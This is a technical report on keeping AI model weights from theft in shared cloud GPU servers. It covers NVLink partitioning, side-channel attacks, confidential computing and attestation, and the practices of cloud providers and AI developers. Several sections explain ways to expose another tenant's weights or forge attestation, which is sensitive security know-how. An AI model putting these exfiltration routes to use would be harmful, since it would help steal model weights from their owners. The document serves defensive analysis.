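A bookkeeping error could expose some of the weights without any attack on Fabric Manager. On H100 servers, Fabric Manager identifies GPUs by their position on the board and leaves their PCIe addresses blank, so the hypervisor has to keep its own list matching positions to addresses. If that list swaps GPUs 4 and 5, the developer's guest gets GPUs 1, 2, 3 and 5, but the switches connect GPU 5 to GPUs 6, 7 and 8, which belong to the new tenant. With a modified driver, the new tenant might then read the quarter of the model on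 GPU 5. The developer would probably notice the error, because GPU 5 couldn't exchange data with the developer's other three GPUs over NVLink.

### Racks with 72 linked GPUs

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 extends NVLink to a whole rack. It has nine switch trays and 18 compute trays, each with two Grace CPUs and four Blackwell GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *MNNVL User Guide*. At 180 GB each, the rack's 72 GPUs have about 13 TB of memory, enough for 6.5 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each. Its successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, also links 72 GPUs, so it needs similar controls, though the details may differ.

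Each compute tray is a host with its own operating system. According to NVIDIA's *Slurm Workload Management*, a service called IMEX lets a program on one tray use GPU memory on another. A model spread over all 18 trays therefore depends on the security of 18 hosts. An intruder who controls any one host has four GPUs linked to the other 68, and may be able to read the whole model over those links.

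Fabric Manager, the subnet manager and NMX-Controller control the rack's links. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* describes a setup in which they run on one of the switch trays, outside the hosts that run customers' work. By default, they put all 72 GPUs in one partition. To separate two customers, an administrator deletes that partition, creates two new ones, assigns 36 GPUs to each, and resets the GPUs so the change takes effect.

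On the same page, NVIDIA warns that partitions don't isolate other networks or storage, and advises operators to check whether they need partitions at all, because the job scheduler and IMEX often provide enough isolation. That may be reasonable for teams within one company. But NVIDIA notes elsewhere that IMEX separates jobs at the driver level. A customer with full control of a tray can replace the driver, so customers who don't trust each other need separate partitions.

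Even separate partitions can fail to isolate two GPUs on the same tray. Extended GPU Memory (EGM) lets GPUs use part of the Grace CPU's memory as if it were their own. Two GPUs attached to the same CPU can both reach this memory, and their requests bypass the translation stage that normally confines each guest. Nvidia warns that isolation fails if the GPUs belong to different guests. One guest could read any weights that the other keeps in this memory. Nvidia recommends turning EGM off when a partition includes only some of a tray's GPUs. Administrators change this setting in the tray's BIOS through the baseboard management controller, so the developer has to trust that controller too.

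An intruder who took over the NMX-Controller could merge two customers' partitions, which could expose the weights on up to 72 GPUs to a hostile tenant. The switch trays run an Nvidia operating system, NVOS, which also needs security updates. In February, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026) covered flaws in NVOS's configuration software, and AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) lists the GB300 version of NVOS among the affected products.

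Some operators may also let tenants change their own partitions. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning* describes management software that lets a tenant partition its GPUs without knowing how the rack is wired. This software has to check that a tenant changes only its own partitions. If that check failed, a tenant might add one of its GPUs to another tenant's partition.

### Attacks over NVLink

The published attacks over NVLink used much older hardware, and most stayed inside one virtual machine or operating system. Dutta and colleagues used a DGX-1, a 2016 Nvidia server with eight P100 GPUs. They found that when one GPU reads another's memory, the data goes into the L2 cache of the GPU that owns the memory. An attacker can therefore check remotely which of its own data the victim has pushed out of that cache, much as Jin and colleagues did with the TLB.

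The researchers used this to identify which application was running on the remote GPU and how many neurons were in one layer of a small neural network. They also built a covert channel that carried 3.95 MB per second, fast enough to steal a large model of 140 GB in about ten hours. However, both programs ran as ordinary processes on the same machine, and the attacker's GPU had permission to use memory on the victim's. A correctly configured partition would deny that access to another guest.

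*NVBleed* uses traffic over the links instead of the cache. Its covert channel works because even a 4-byte transfer by one program delays another program's transfer by more than 10%. The researchers also read Nvidia's performance counters, which include other users' traffic on a shared link. With both signals, they could tell apart 18 applications, including ten neural networks, inside one virtual machine.

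Only one of the attacks crossed between virtual machines. The researchers rented a Google Cloud instance with four V100s and created two guests on it with two GPUs each. An unused NVLink still connected the two pairs. The victim rendered 3D characters in Blender, and the attacker identified the character from the counters on its own GPU. The counters rose and fell with the victim's traffic, even though none of it crossed the link between the guests.

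| Attack | GPUs | Best result | Did it cross virtual machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert channel through the L2 cache | P100 | 3.95 MB per second, 1.3% errors | No |
| Covert channel through delays on the links | V100 | 70,590 bits per second, 4.78% errors | No |
| Identifying 18 applications | P100 and V100 | F1 score of 97.78% | No |
| Identifying 50 Blender characters | V100 | F1 score of 88.57% | Yes, between two guests the researchers had created |

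The researchers call this last result a cross-VM attack on Google's cloud, but they controlled both guests and had set up the division between them, so it doesn't show that one Google customer can observe another. Disabling the unused link, as Kardashevskiy proposed for similar GPUs, might have stopped the leak. Blocking access to the counters would also help, but the host can't rely on the guest's driver to do this, because a guest can install an older driver that allows access.

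None of these attacks read another guest's weights or tested whether a guest can get past a Fabric Manager partition. *NVBleed* leaves NVSwitch for future work. A partition covers only NVLink, and GPUs in one server share other hardware too. For example, *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) is about a timing channel between GPUs through the host's memory.

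## Can the host be removed from the trusted components?

Whoever controls the hypervisor can read the weights under any of the four ways to assign a GPU. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by combining hardware that keeps a guest's data from the host with signed proof of what the guest is running. NVIDIA presents it to model developers as a defense against theft by the infrastructure's owner. It blocks the host's direct access to the weights and, with well-tuned software, slows a served model by only a few percent. But it currently works only with whole GPUs, and someone with physical access to a server can forge the proof.

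### A guest that the hypervisor can't read

The first requirement is a processor with Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's SEV-SNP. Both give each confidential guest its own temporary memory key, which the hypervisor never has. As Gu and colleagues explain, an engine inside the processor encrypts the guest's data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on its way back.

Encryption alone wouldn't stop a hypervisor from swapping two of the guest's memory pages or restoring an old copy of one, so TDX and SEV-SNP also restrict how the hypervisor can handle those pages. With TDX, a small module runs in a special processor mode between the host and the guest and manages their separation, according to *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* in the Linux kernel documentation. With SEV-SNP, the processor keeps a table of which guest owns each page.

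Encrypting a confidential guest's private memory also protects it from other customers. A customer who escapes their own virtual machine through a hypervisor flaw such as CVE-2026-99312 should find only ciphertext there.

The guest leaves some pages unprotected so that it can exchange data with disks, network cards and the GPU. By default, devices can use DMA only on these shared pages, and the guest has to encrypt anything secret before putting it there.

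### A GPU that shuts out the host

The operator assigns the GPU by passthrough and turns on its confidential mode, which takes effect at the next reset. The GPU then reserves most of its memory as a protected region. Once a compute unit has used this region, the hardware blocks that unit from accessing memory outside it, so a program can't copy weights to memory the host can read.

A firewall on the card blocks the host from accessing the protected region through the BARs and hides most control registers. Gu and colleagues repeated their scan of an H100's BAR0 with the mode on. 99.78% of the reads returned zero, and only 1,042 returned another value, down from about 333,000. Nvidia hasn't documented what all of those registers do, and the researchers want the company to explain why they have to stay visible.

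The mode also closes some less obvious routes. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, it disables the card's hardware debugging port and performance counters, and limits the baseboard management controller to basic information about the card's health.

On an H100, the weights are still in plaintext in GPU memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that the next generation, Blackwell, adds memory encryption, but in its August release notes NVIDIA (2025) mentions this only for the RTX Pro 6000, whose memory chips are outside the GPU's package. An attacker would have to open an H100's package to tap its memory, which would probably destroy the chip, according to Gu and colleagues.

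### Session keys and attestation

The guest's driver and the GPU need to exchange messages that the host can't read. They start with a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets them agree on a secret that someone who only sees their messages can't compute. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from this secret. The copy engines use 32, with separate keys for each direction, and the other 12 protect control messages, memory clearing and error reports.

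The encryption method, AES-GCM, attaches a tag to each message so the receiver can detect any change. Both sides also keep a counter that advances with every message, so the receiver rejects any old message the host resends.

These protections don't help if the guest is talking to a fake GPU, so the guest asks for attestation. Nvidia burns a unique private key into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU uses this key to certify a second key, which it derives partly from its firmware measurements. It then uses the second key to sign a report containing 64 measurements, mostly hashes of firmware and settings.

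Software in the guest then verifies the certificates, checks with an Nvidia service whether any have been revoked, and compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values. The GPU accepts no work until the guest marks it as ready.

The processor produces a similar report about the guest. In the design NVIDIA recommends, the developer delivers the model encrypted, and a key-release service checks the evidence before it sends the key to the guest. The service needs to check both reports, because a genuine confidential guest could still send the weights to a GPU with its confidential mode off.

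### Loading the weights again

Suppose a developer loads a 16 GB model in a guest that has just received the key over an encrypted network connection. The guest reads the encrypted file from disk and decrypts it into private memory. On an ordinary server, the host could then read the weights, but here it sees ciphertext.

The GPU can't read the guest's private memory either, so the driver encrypts the weights again with a session key, one piece at a time, and puts each piece in a staging buffer, also called a bounce buffer, in shared memory. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the piece, checks its tag, and decrypts it into the protected region. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured pieces of about 517 KB on Nvidia's B200. At that size, the driver sends the model in about 31,000 pieces.

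| Stage | What an ordinary host can read | What the host sees in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| The file is on disk | Ciphertext and the file's size | The same |
| The key reaches the guest | The key, in the guest's memory | Encrypted network traffic |
| The guest decrypts the file | The weights | Ciphertext |
| The weights move to the GPU | The weights | Ciphertext, with its size and timing |
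| The model answers requests | The weights, through the BARs | Encrypted data, with its size and timing |
| The host takes the GPU back | Possibly leftover weights | Memory that the GPU has wiped |

The last row addresses a weakness of ordinary passthrough, where the provider has to make sure the card is cleared. In confidential mode, the GPU's security processor can trigger a reset that deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the host can access it.

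### What the staging buffers cost

Encryption slows transfers between the CPU and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai measured about 10 GB per second on a B200. At that speed, loading the 16 GB model takes 1.6 seconds, which hardly matters for a model that stays loaded for weeks. More CPU threads don't help, because the driver encrypts each GPU's traffic on a single core.

The delay in starting GPU programs matters more. A language model launches many of these programs, and the driver has to send each launch over an encrypted channel. In Asad and Grunseid's test, this raised the time per launch from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. A simulated token step with about 181 launches took 6.36 milliseconds instead of 2.64.

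An operator can avoid most of this delay with CUDA graphs, an Nvidia feature that records a series of GPU programs and submits them together. With the whole step in one graph, the time rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

| Workload | GPUs | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Serving on one GPU, unmodified software without CUDA graphs | B200 | 35–39% |
| Serving on one GPU, patched software with CUDA graphs | B200 | Under 1% |
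| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | B200 | About 1.5% |
| Serving the same model on eight GPUs | B200 | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | B200 | 10–13% |
| Serving a 397-billion-parameter model, 14 settings | B300 | 1.0–7.5% |

The B300 results come from NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. It advertises up to 98% of normal performance, which is a little generous as a summary because the average loss was 4.9% with 1,024-token prompts and 2.8% with 8,192-token prompts.

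Both companies have an interest in reporting low overhead, but their results broadly agree with earlier ones. On Hopper GPUs, Zhu and colleagues found performance losses of a few percent for typical language model queries, mainly because of transfers between the CPU and the GPU. Servers that often switch models probably lose more, since each switch sends new weights through the staging buffers. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites a study in which switching was faster without confidential mode.

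### Admitting the GPU to the guest's memory

A newer design removes the staging buffers by letting the GPU read the guest's private memory directly. It relies on a PCIe standard called the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP). Intel's version is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV Trusted I/O (SEV-TIO).

The process has four main steps:

1. The processor and the GPU set up an encrypted PCIe link, whose keys the hypervisor doesn't have.
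2. The GPU locks its configuration so that the host can't change it unnoticed.
3. The guest checks the GPU's identity, firmware and settings, and decides whether to accept it.
4. If the guest accepts it, the IOMMU lets the GPU use DMA on the guest's private memory.

The hypervisor no longer has final control over which private pages the GPU can reach. With TDX Connect, the TDX module manages the address translations for that access. With SEV-TIO, the IOMMU uses a separate table that tracks which devices a guest has accepted.

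With direct access, the hardware on the link encrypts the data, so the driver doesn't have to encrypt it on a CPU core. Gu and colleagues also point out that developers of GPU software would no longer have to decide which data needs protection, a choice they could get wrong. However, the guest has to trust the GPU more, because a GPU with compromised firmware might be able to read the guest's private memory, which it can't do when staging buffers are used.

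Nvidia says Blackwell GPUs can support TDISP, but the software isn't finished. Nvidia's 590 driver and the 595 driver that Asad and Grunseid tested both still used staging buffers on Hopper and Blackwell. Linux gained basic support for PCIe link encryption in version 6.19, in February 2026. Later that month, *PCI/TSM: coco/sev-guest* (Kardashevskiy, 2026) proposed patches for the second of four planned phases on AMD processors, with secure DMA planned for the third.

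Intel is at a similar stage. *PCI/TSM* (Xu, 2026) proposed 31 patches in March for link encryption through TDX, and in April Intel updated its specification of how guests and hypervisors communicate under TDX Connect. The direct path works only if the processor, GPU, firmware, drivers and any PCIe switch between the processor and GPU all support it. None of the benchmarks in the table used it.

### Which arrangements work with it today

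Nvidia released drivers for one confidential GPU per guest in February 2024 and for several in February 2025, according to Gu, Levine and colleagues. When they wrote, Nvidia's documentation listed MIG with confidential computing as an official configuration, but no driver supported it.

That driver is still not available. Nvidia's *Reference Implementations*, which describes software released in May 2026, states that "MIG and vGPU are not supported in CC mode." In *MIG + Confidential Computing*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reported that MIG worked on a card until they turned on confidential mode. Another thread, *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, points out that Nvidia's first white paper included support for several tenants on one GPU, but the newer one leaves it out.

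| Arrangement | Support in Nvidia's confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Passthrough of one GPU | H100, H200, B200, B300 and RTX Pro 6000 |
| Passthrough of several Hopper GPUs | All eight GPUs and four switches to one guest, with NVLink unencrypted |
| Passthrough of several Blackwell GPUs | Up to eight B200s or B300s, with NVLink encrypted |
| SR-IOV and vGPU | None |
| MIG | None |

B300 support came with version 1.1.0 of the same software, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*.

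A developer with a small model therefore has to choose between sharing a GPU and keeping the host out. Keeping the host out requires a whole 80 GB H100, even for a 16 GB model. If Nvidia releases MIG support, tenants will share a chip again, and the cache leak between MIG instances may return.

Several confidential guests can share a server if each has its own GPU. The operator has to put every GPU on the server in confidential mode, so it can't rent some of them out as ordinary MIG instances. Confidential mode also doesn't support vGPU, so the operator can't use vGPU's live migration.

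Eight B200s with 180 GB each hold up to 720 billion parameters at 2 bytes per parameter. To run a larger model, a developer has to connect several guests over a network. In the August 2025 release, confidential mode didn't support GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card access GPU memory directly, so data sent between servers had to go through the guests, which is slower.

On Hopper servers, NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption to improve performance. No other tenant can use the links, but someone who tapped them could read the traffic. Blackwell encrypts the traffic, which protects it from both tapping and the switches.

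AMD's and Intel's GPUs are further behind Nvidia's. In 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* described Nvidia's as the only confidential accelerator being introduced on a large scale. SEV-TIO and TDX Connect are processor features and don't by themselves make an AMD Instinct or Intel Max GPU confidential. The GPU would also need to protect its memory from the host driver and prove its configuration. AMD notes that TDISP requires devices to isolate guest data from host software. TDISP can cover a single SR-IOV virtual function, so vendors could eventually offer confidential shares of a GPU.

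### What the host can still observe

In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), Gu and colleagues tested whether data is protected as it moves between the guest and an H100. They identified six paths and found a leak or weakness in five, though none of these exposed the model weights.

The clearest leak is in the channel between the driver and the GPU System Processor. The driver encrypts the contents of each command but leaves the headers in plaintext. Researchers working from the hypervisor found a table with the address of every message in the queues and could follow which messages were active. A malicious host might also change the headers to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands.

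Transfers of 4,096 bytes through this channel took noticeably longer than small ones, so a host could also estimate their size from timing, without decrypting them. The host sees when the guest sends work to the GPU and when results return, and could probably use this to estimate the length of a model's answers, much as a neighboring tenant can under MIG.

The signals that report when the GPU has finished clearing memory are also unprotected, so a host might forge one. The researchers reported these findings to Nvidia. They note that newer drivers use separate keys for memory clearing, but the clearing commands remain readable.

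The sixth path carries the weights and runs through Nvidia's closed-source CUDA software, so Gu and colleagues couldn't fully check it and had to infer how it should work. Asad and Grunseid provide some indirect support for that inference. They copied 8.25 GiB from a confidential GPU to the guest and counted 8.44 GiB passing through the guest's decryption software, which suggests the GPU had encrypted all of it. The weights travel in the other direction, but probably through similar code. An independent check of that code would still be worthwhile, because a mistake there could expose the whole model.

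### Forging the proof

The most serious published attack, *TEE.fail* (2025) by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, targets the processor's memory encryption rather than the GPU. The attacker places a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the device costs under $1,000 and can capture all the memory traffic in a DDR5 server.

The recorded traffic is encrypted, but the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. If a piece of data has only a few possible values, the attacker can learn which ciphertext stands for each one. The researchers used this to extract the secret keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports, on machines that Intel's own service rated as fully up to date.

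A dishonest provider with such a key could start an ordinary guest, whose memory it can read, and sign a report that describes the guest as confidential. A genuine GPU in the same server would supply its own genuine report. If the key-release service accepted both reports, it would send the key for the weights to that guest, and the provider could read it. The provider could do this on a different server from the one it attacked.

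The researchers showed they could run GPU workloads without protection and still pass Nvidia's attestation, but they didn't steal a company's weights this way. The attack also requires control of the server's operating system kernel, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). An intruder would have to gain that control, which a provider already has.

The processor vendors don't plan to fix it. Intel (2025) responded that such physical attacks remain out of scope, repeating its response to WireTap and Battering RAM, two earlier attacks on DDR4 servers. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation.

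These replies are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's white paper of two months earlier. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Nvidia's goals include protection against devices inserted on PCIe and DDR memory connections. Nvidia can encrypt the PCIe traffic, but it relies on Intel and AMD to protect the memory.

Other attacks need only software. Gu and colleagues cite many, including RMPocalypse and Heracles against SEV-SNP in 2025 and TELESCOPE against TDX in 2026. RMPocalypse let a malicious hypervisor corrupt the page ownership table while the processor was still setting it up. TELESCOPE uses performance counters on a neighboring processor core to leak data from a guest.

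Vendors can fix many of these flaws with new firmware, and attestation helps enforce the fix, because a key-release service can refuse any server that reports an old version. Attestation can't detect a flaw that nobody has disclosed, or distinguish a forged report from a real one if the attacker has a valid signing key that the vendor hasn't revoked.

### Who still has to be trusted

Confidential computing replaces trust in the host with trust in a smaller group of components and people.

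| Still trusted | What happens to the weights if it is malicious or broken |
|---|---|
| The processor, its firmware and its vendor | The host may read guest memory or forge a report |
| The GPU, its firmware and Nvidia | The host may reach plaintext weights in GPU memory |
| The guest's operating system, drivers and serving software | An intruder in the guest can copy the weights |
| The key-release service and its rules | It may send the key to the wrong guest |
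| People with physical access to the server | They may extract a signing key and forge a report |

The guest's own software is probably the easiest target for an outsider. Attestation proves which software started, but not that it is free of flaws, so a server with an exploitable bug can pass every check and receive the key.

The developer also has to set strict rules for the key-release service. If it accepts any confidential guest, the host can start one with its own software and obtain the key. The rules should name the exact guest image and the oldest acceptable firmware, and reject GPUs in Nvidia's developer mode. In that mode, the performance counters work and the card accepts jobs without waiting for attestation.

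The host can still interrupt the service, but this doesn't reveal the weights, because the keys for the guest's memory and the GPU session disappear when the guest shuts down or the GPU resets.

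## Which arrangements do cloud providers and AI developers use?

Cloud providers sell shares of GPUs, whole GPUs, entire servers and confidential GPU instances. Their documents are fairly clear about what customers can rent, but not about which of these options hosts the most valuable model weights. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly said which arrangement it uses to serve its models.

| Offer | What keeps the provider's staff away from the weights | Outside evidence |
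|---|---|---|
| Share of a GPU | The provider's internal rules | No public review of these services is known |
| Whole GPU on AWS | A host design with no way for staff to log in | A 2023 design review that doesn't name GPUs |
| Bare-metal server | No hypervisor, but the provider keeps the hardware | Varies by provider |
| Confidential GPU instance | Encryption, hardware barriers and attestation | Published tests of the hardware, including successful attacks |

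### Who rents a share of a GPU?

Jin and colleagues name four providers that rent out virtualized GPUs: Microsoft Azure (the NVadsA10 v5 series), Alibaba Cloud (sgn and vgn), Tencent Cloud (GNV4v) and Vultr. Such services usually use an A10 divided with Nvidia vGPU. Many customers want virtual desktops or cloud gaming, which MIG didn't suit because its instances didn't support graphics.

Providers at first rented out only whole GPUs, then began sharing them to cut costs and compete on price. A small model may need only a few gigabytes of memory, and a company's internal chatbot may sit idle most of the day. A customer who rents a whole card pays for the unused memory and time.

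Suppose a whole H100 costs $3 an hour and a quarter of one costs $0.75. A developer with a 16 GB model would save about $19,700 a year by taking the quarter. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much sharing adds to the risk of theft:

break-even increase in yearly risk = yearly saving ÷ loss from a theft

If a stolen model would cost its developer $100,000, sharing a GPU with strangers is worth it financially as long as it adds less than about 20 percentage points to the yearly risk of theft. If the loss would be $100 million, the limit is 0.02 percentage points, and nobody has the data to show that sharing adds so little risk.

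Developers of valuable models also have less to gain from sharing GPUs. Their largest models each fill several GPUs, and they can keep a popular model's GPUs busy by serving many users from one copy of the weights. Those users send only text, so none of them runs code on the GPUs.

### AWS's claim about its own staff

AWS, the world's largest cloud provider, runs virtual machines on its Nitro System, which moves storage and networking onto separate cards, uses a small hypervisor, and has a security chip to protect firmware. According to Wilson's *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (2026), the host has no SSH, shell or interactive debugging. Staff can only maintain a server through a limited set of logged commands, and AWS says none of these can access customer data.

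If the claim holds, an administrator cannot read a guest's memory with debugging tools, which is the easiest way to get a guest's data under ordinary passthrough. AWS applies the claim to GPUs too. In a 2024 statement quoted by AWSInsider (2024), it said its employees have no mechanism to access data that customers send to a GPU, and named its P4, P5, G5 and G6 instances. AWS has also written the restrictions into its service terms.

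The main outside support for AWS's claims about its Nitro System comes from NCC Group, a British security consultancy that AWS hired in late 2022. Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* lists seven claims that NCC Group affirmed, including that staff can't log in to the host, that no administrative command can access customer content there, and that no employee can install code directly.

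None of the seven claims mentions GPUs, though the one about customer content would presumably cover GPU memory. The review also looked at the architecture, so it is better evidence that AWS designed the system sensibly than that every server is free of flaws. NCC Group's *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad* (2023), the Spanish edition of the report, warns that the firm's services don't guarantee a system's security.

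In 2026 AWS added a mathematical proof for part of its hypervisor. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component that controls all access to guests' memory, processor state and devices. The proof is 330,000 lines long, according to Wilson, and covers the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. It assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly.

The proof is much stronger evidence than a design review, and it addresses the kind of hypervisor flaw that let guests read host memory on other clouds in 2026. But AWS has announced the component only for instances with Graviton5, its own processor. AWS's H100 instances use AMD processors, so the proof doesn't yet cover them.

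### Restricting staff and encrypting against the host

AWS calls the Nitro restrictions "always on" confidential computing. Unlike the hardware protections usually called confidential computing, they only limit what AWS's staff can do with a host that AWS still controls.

The difference would matter if AWS itself changed the host. Nitro servers run only software that AWS has signed, which stops a lone employee from installing a tool to copy weights. If AWS signed a hypervisor that copied guests' memory, whether under a court order or because an intruder had taken over its release process, an ordinary GPU instance would have no other protection. With Nvidia's confidential mode and a confidential guest, the same hypervisor should be able to copy only ciphertext.

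AWS offers attestation, and a session summarized in *AWS re:Invent 2025* describes extending it to GPU instances. A customer builds a fixed machine image, and AWS's key service releases the key for the model weights only to an instance that proves it started from that image. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* recommends such images to keep out the customer's own staff. They are useful for that, but AWS's platform supplies the proof, so it can't protect a customer who distrusts AWS.

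A developer can also have AWS run its models through the Bedrock service. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* explains that models run in accounts that their developers can't access, which protects users' data from the developers. A developer therefore can't inspect the guest that holds its weights and has to rely on AWS for both the guest and the host.

Microsoft and Google also rent out whole GPUs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) uses AWS as its example of limits on operators, while for Microsoft and Google it names their confidential virtual machines. On Microsoft's and Google's ordinary GPU instances, the host has the same powers as any passthrough host, subject to the provider's internal controls.

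### Confidential instances

Azure and Google Cloud both sell confidential instances with H100s. Azure's use AMD SEV-SNP, and Google's use Intel TDX. In 2026 Google began previewing Confidential G4 virtual machines with RTX Pro 6000 cards. NVIDIA calls these virtual machines the first confidential offering of Blackwell GPUs in the cloud.

These services use hardware to restrict what the hypervisor and the provider's administrators can do, so the customer doesn't have to rely on the provider's assurances about its staff. The published tests covered the processors and GPUs, but not how Azure or Google runs them. The provider also keeps physical access to the servers, which the TEE.fail attack requires.

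Google uses the same technology to offer Gemini on Blackwell servers in customers' data centers. NVIDIA says the combination of performance and confidential computing makes this possible. The arrangement reverses the usual roles, because the customer owns the host and Google wants to keep its model weights from the customer. Encryption may not be enough to protect the weights, because the customer can open the server and attach equipment to its memory.

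### Bare-metal servers

Some GPU clouds, including CoreWeave and Oracle, rent out servers with no hypervisor. A customer who rents the whole machine controls its operating system and GPU driver, and shares the server with no other tenant. If the provider instead runs a managed container service on the machine, the provider may keep administrator rights and be able to read the customer's model weights through the driver.

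Even without those rights, the provider still controls the building, the baseboard management controller and the firmware installed before the customer arrived. It may also control a network card with its own processor, and the customer has to confine that card with the IOMMU.

Attackers can also get in through the provider's management systems. The attacker in the NHN Cloud breach may have used stolen credentials to move between machines, and a bare-metal customer could face the same threat through the management controller.

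### What RAND recommends for valuable weights

RAND, a US research institute, defined five security levels for weights in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are meant to withstand attackers that range from leading cyber-capable institutions to the most capable states. RAND advises these levels for models with dangerous capabilities. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, it strongly recommends confidential computing for them when the technology is available, with three conditions:

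- The protected environment resists physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights is created and stored inside that environment.
- The code there is fixed in advance, audited and signed, and the audit checks that it doesn't leak the weights.

TEE.fail showed that today's cloud servers have trouble meeting the first condition. A provider could add guards, cameras and locked racks, but the developer would again have to trust the provider.

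The second condition rules out the most convenient design, in which the cloud provider's key service holds the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an attacker who took over a developer's AWS administrator account could find the encrypted weights in storage, edit the key's access policy and decrypt them. A key service on the developer's own machines avoids this, but the developer then has to build it and verify attestation correctly. Running the key service inside the protected environment meets RAND's condition, though this is hard on systems with no permanent storage.

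### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) called for GPUs that can prove their identity and for weights that stay encrypted until they are loaded on the GPU. A developer could then encrypt a model for a particular group of GPUs, so that a stolen file would be useless elsewhere. OpenAI also wrote that cloud engineers, data center technicians and anyone who steals or abuses their credentials must not be able to access weights without authorization.

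The statement set goals and did not describe how OpenAI served its models. It called confidential computing for GPUs "nascent" and said the technology needed more investment before it could handle many large models. Some of the needed improvements have since been made, including support for several GPUs in one guest and overheads of a few percent.

OpenAI's later statements are less specific. In a 2025 document about deployments in other countries, OpenAI promised "hardware-backed security" without naming an arrangement. TechRadar's *The models are really devious* reported that OpenAI's hardware chief, Richard Ho, wanted secure execution paths in processors and accelerators. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* mentions its "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements." OpenAI is evidently interested in this kind of protection, but none of these documents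 shows whether the GPUs behind ChatGPT use it.

### Anthropic

The 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic is more detailed, but it too describes a design rather than how Anthropic serves its model, Claude. It recommends using a small program to decrypt and run the model inside the protected environment. The developer and the provider should both be able to audit the program's source code and build it separately to get identical files, so neither can slip in code that leaks the weights or users' data.

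In May 2025 Anthropic reported that the ASL-3 safeguards it uses for more capable models included limits on outgoing network traffic and a rule that two people must authorize certain actions. Traffic limits help against an intruder in the guest but do little against a malicious host, which can copy the weights from memory and send them over a network the provider controls.

That gap led to a public dispute in November 2025. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that weights are at most as secure as the company that hosts them. Anthropic had committed to protect its weights from corporate espionage teams, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Claude from many of their data centers. Habryka wrote that a team at one of those companies could, with an executive's support, get physical access to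 the servers and extract the weights.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, but said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Another Anthropic employee said the policy didn't cover the scenario because it excluded "sophisticated insiders," meaning people with access to systems that process weights. Habryka answered that few readers would take "insiders" to include another company's executives.

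Habryka considered such a theft unlikely. He personally guessed there was about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. Getting caught would have severe legal and commercial consequences. He makes a stronger technical point, which is that unless hardware blocks the host's access, a developer that puts weights in someone else's data center relies partly on the host's incentives.

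In February 2026, Anthropic's list of possible security projects included a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout model development, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). In April it chose two other projects. One was to prototype working under extreme security, including isolated networks. The other was to check that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, which could reveal tampering but wouldn't prevent theft.

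By May Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. But in an October update, Anthropic (2026) said it planned to run inference systems in isolated environments in the near future. It also added goals for platform security and the physical security of data centers, because it was building its own data centers and using more bare-metal servers. Both the data centers and the bare-metal servers reduce its reliance on other companies' hypervisors, though Anthropic hasn't said how much of Claude's traffic will move to them.

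Anthropic removes some details from the public version of its plans to avoid helping attackers. This is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't tell whether Claude's weights are in confidential guests, in ordinary guests that rely on a provider's restrictions, or in both.
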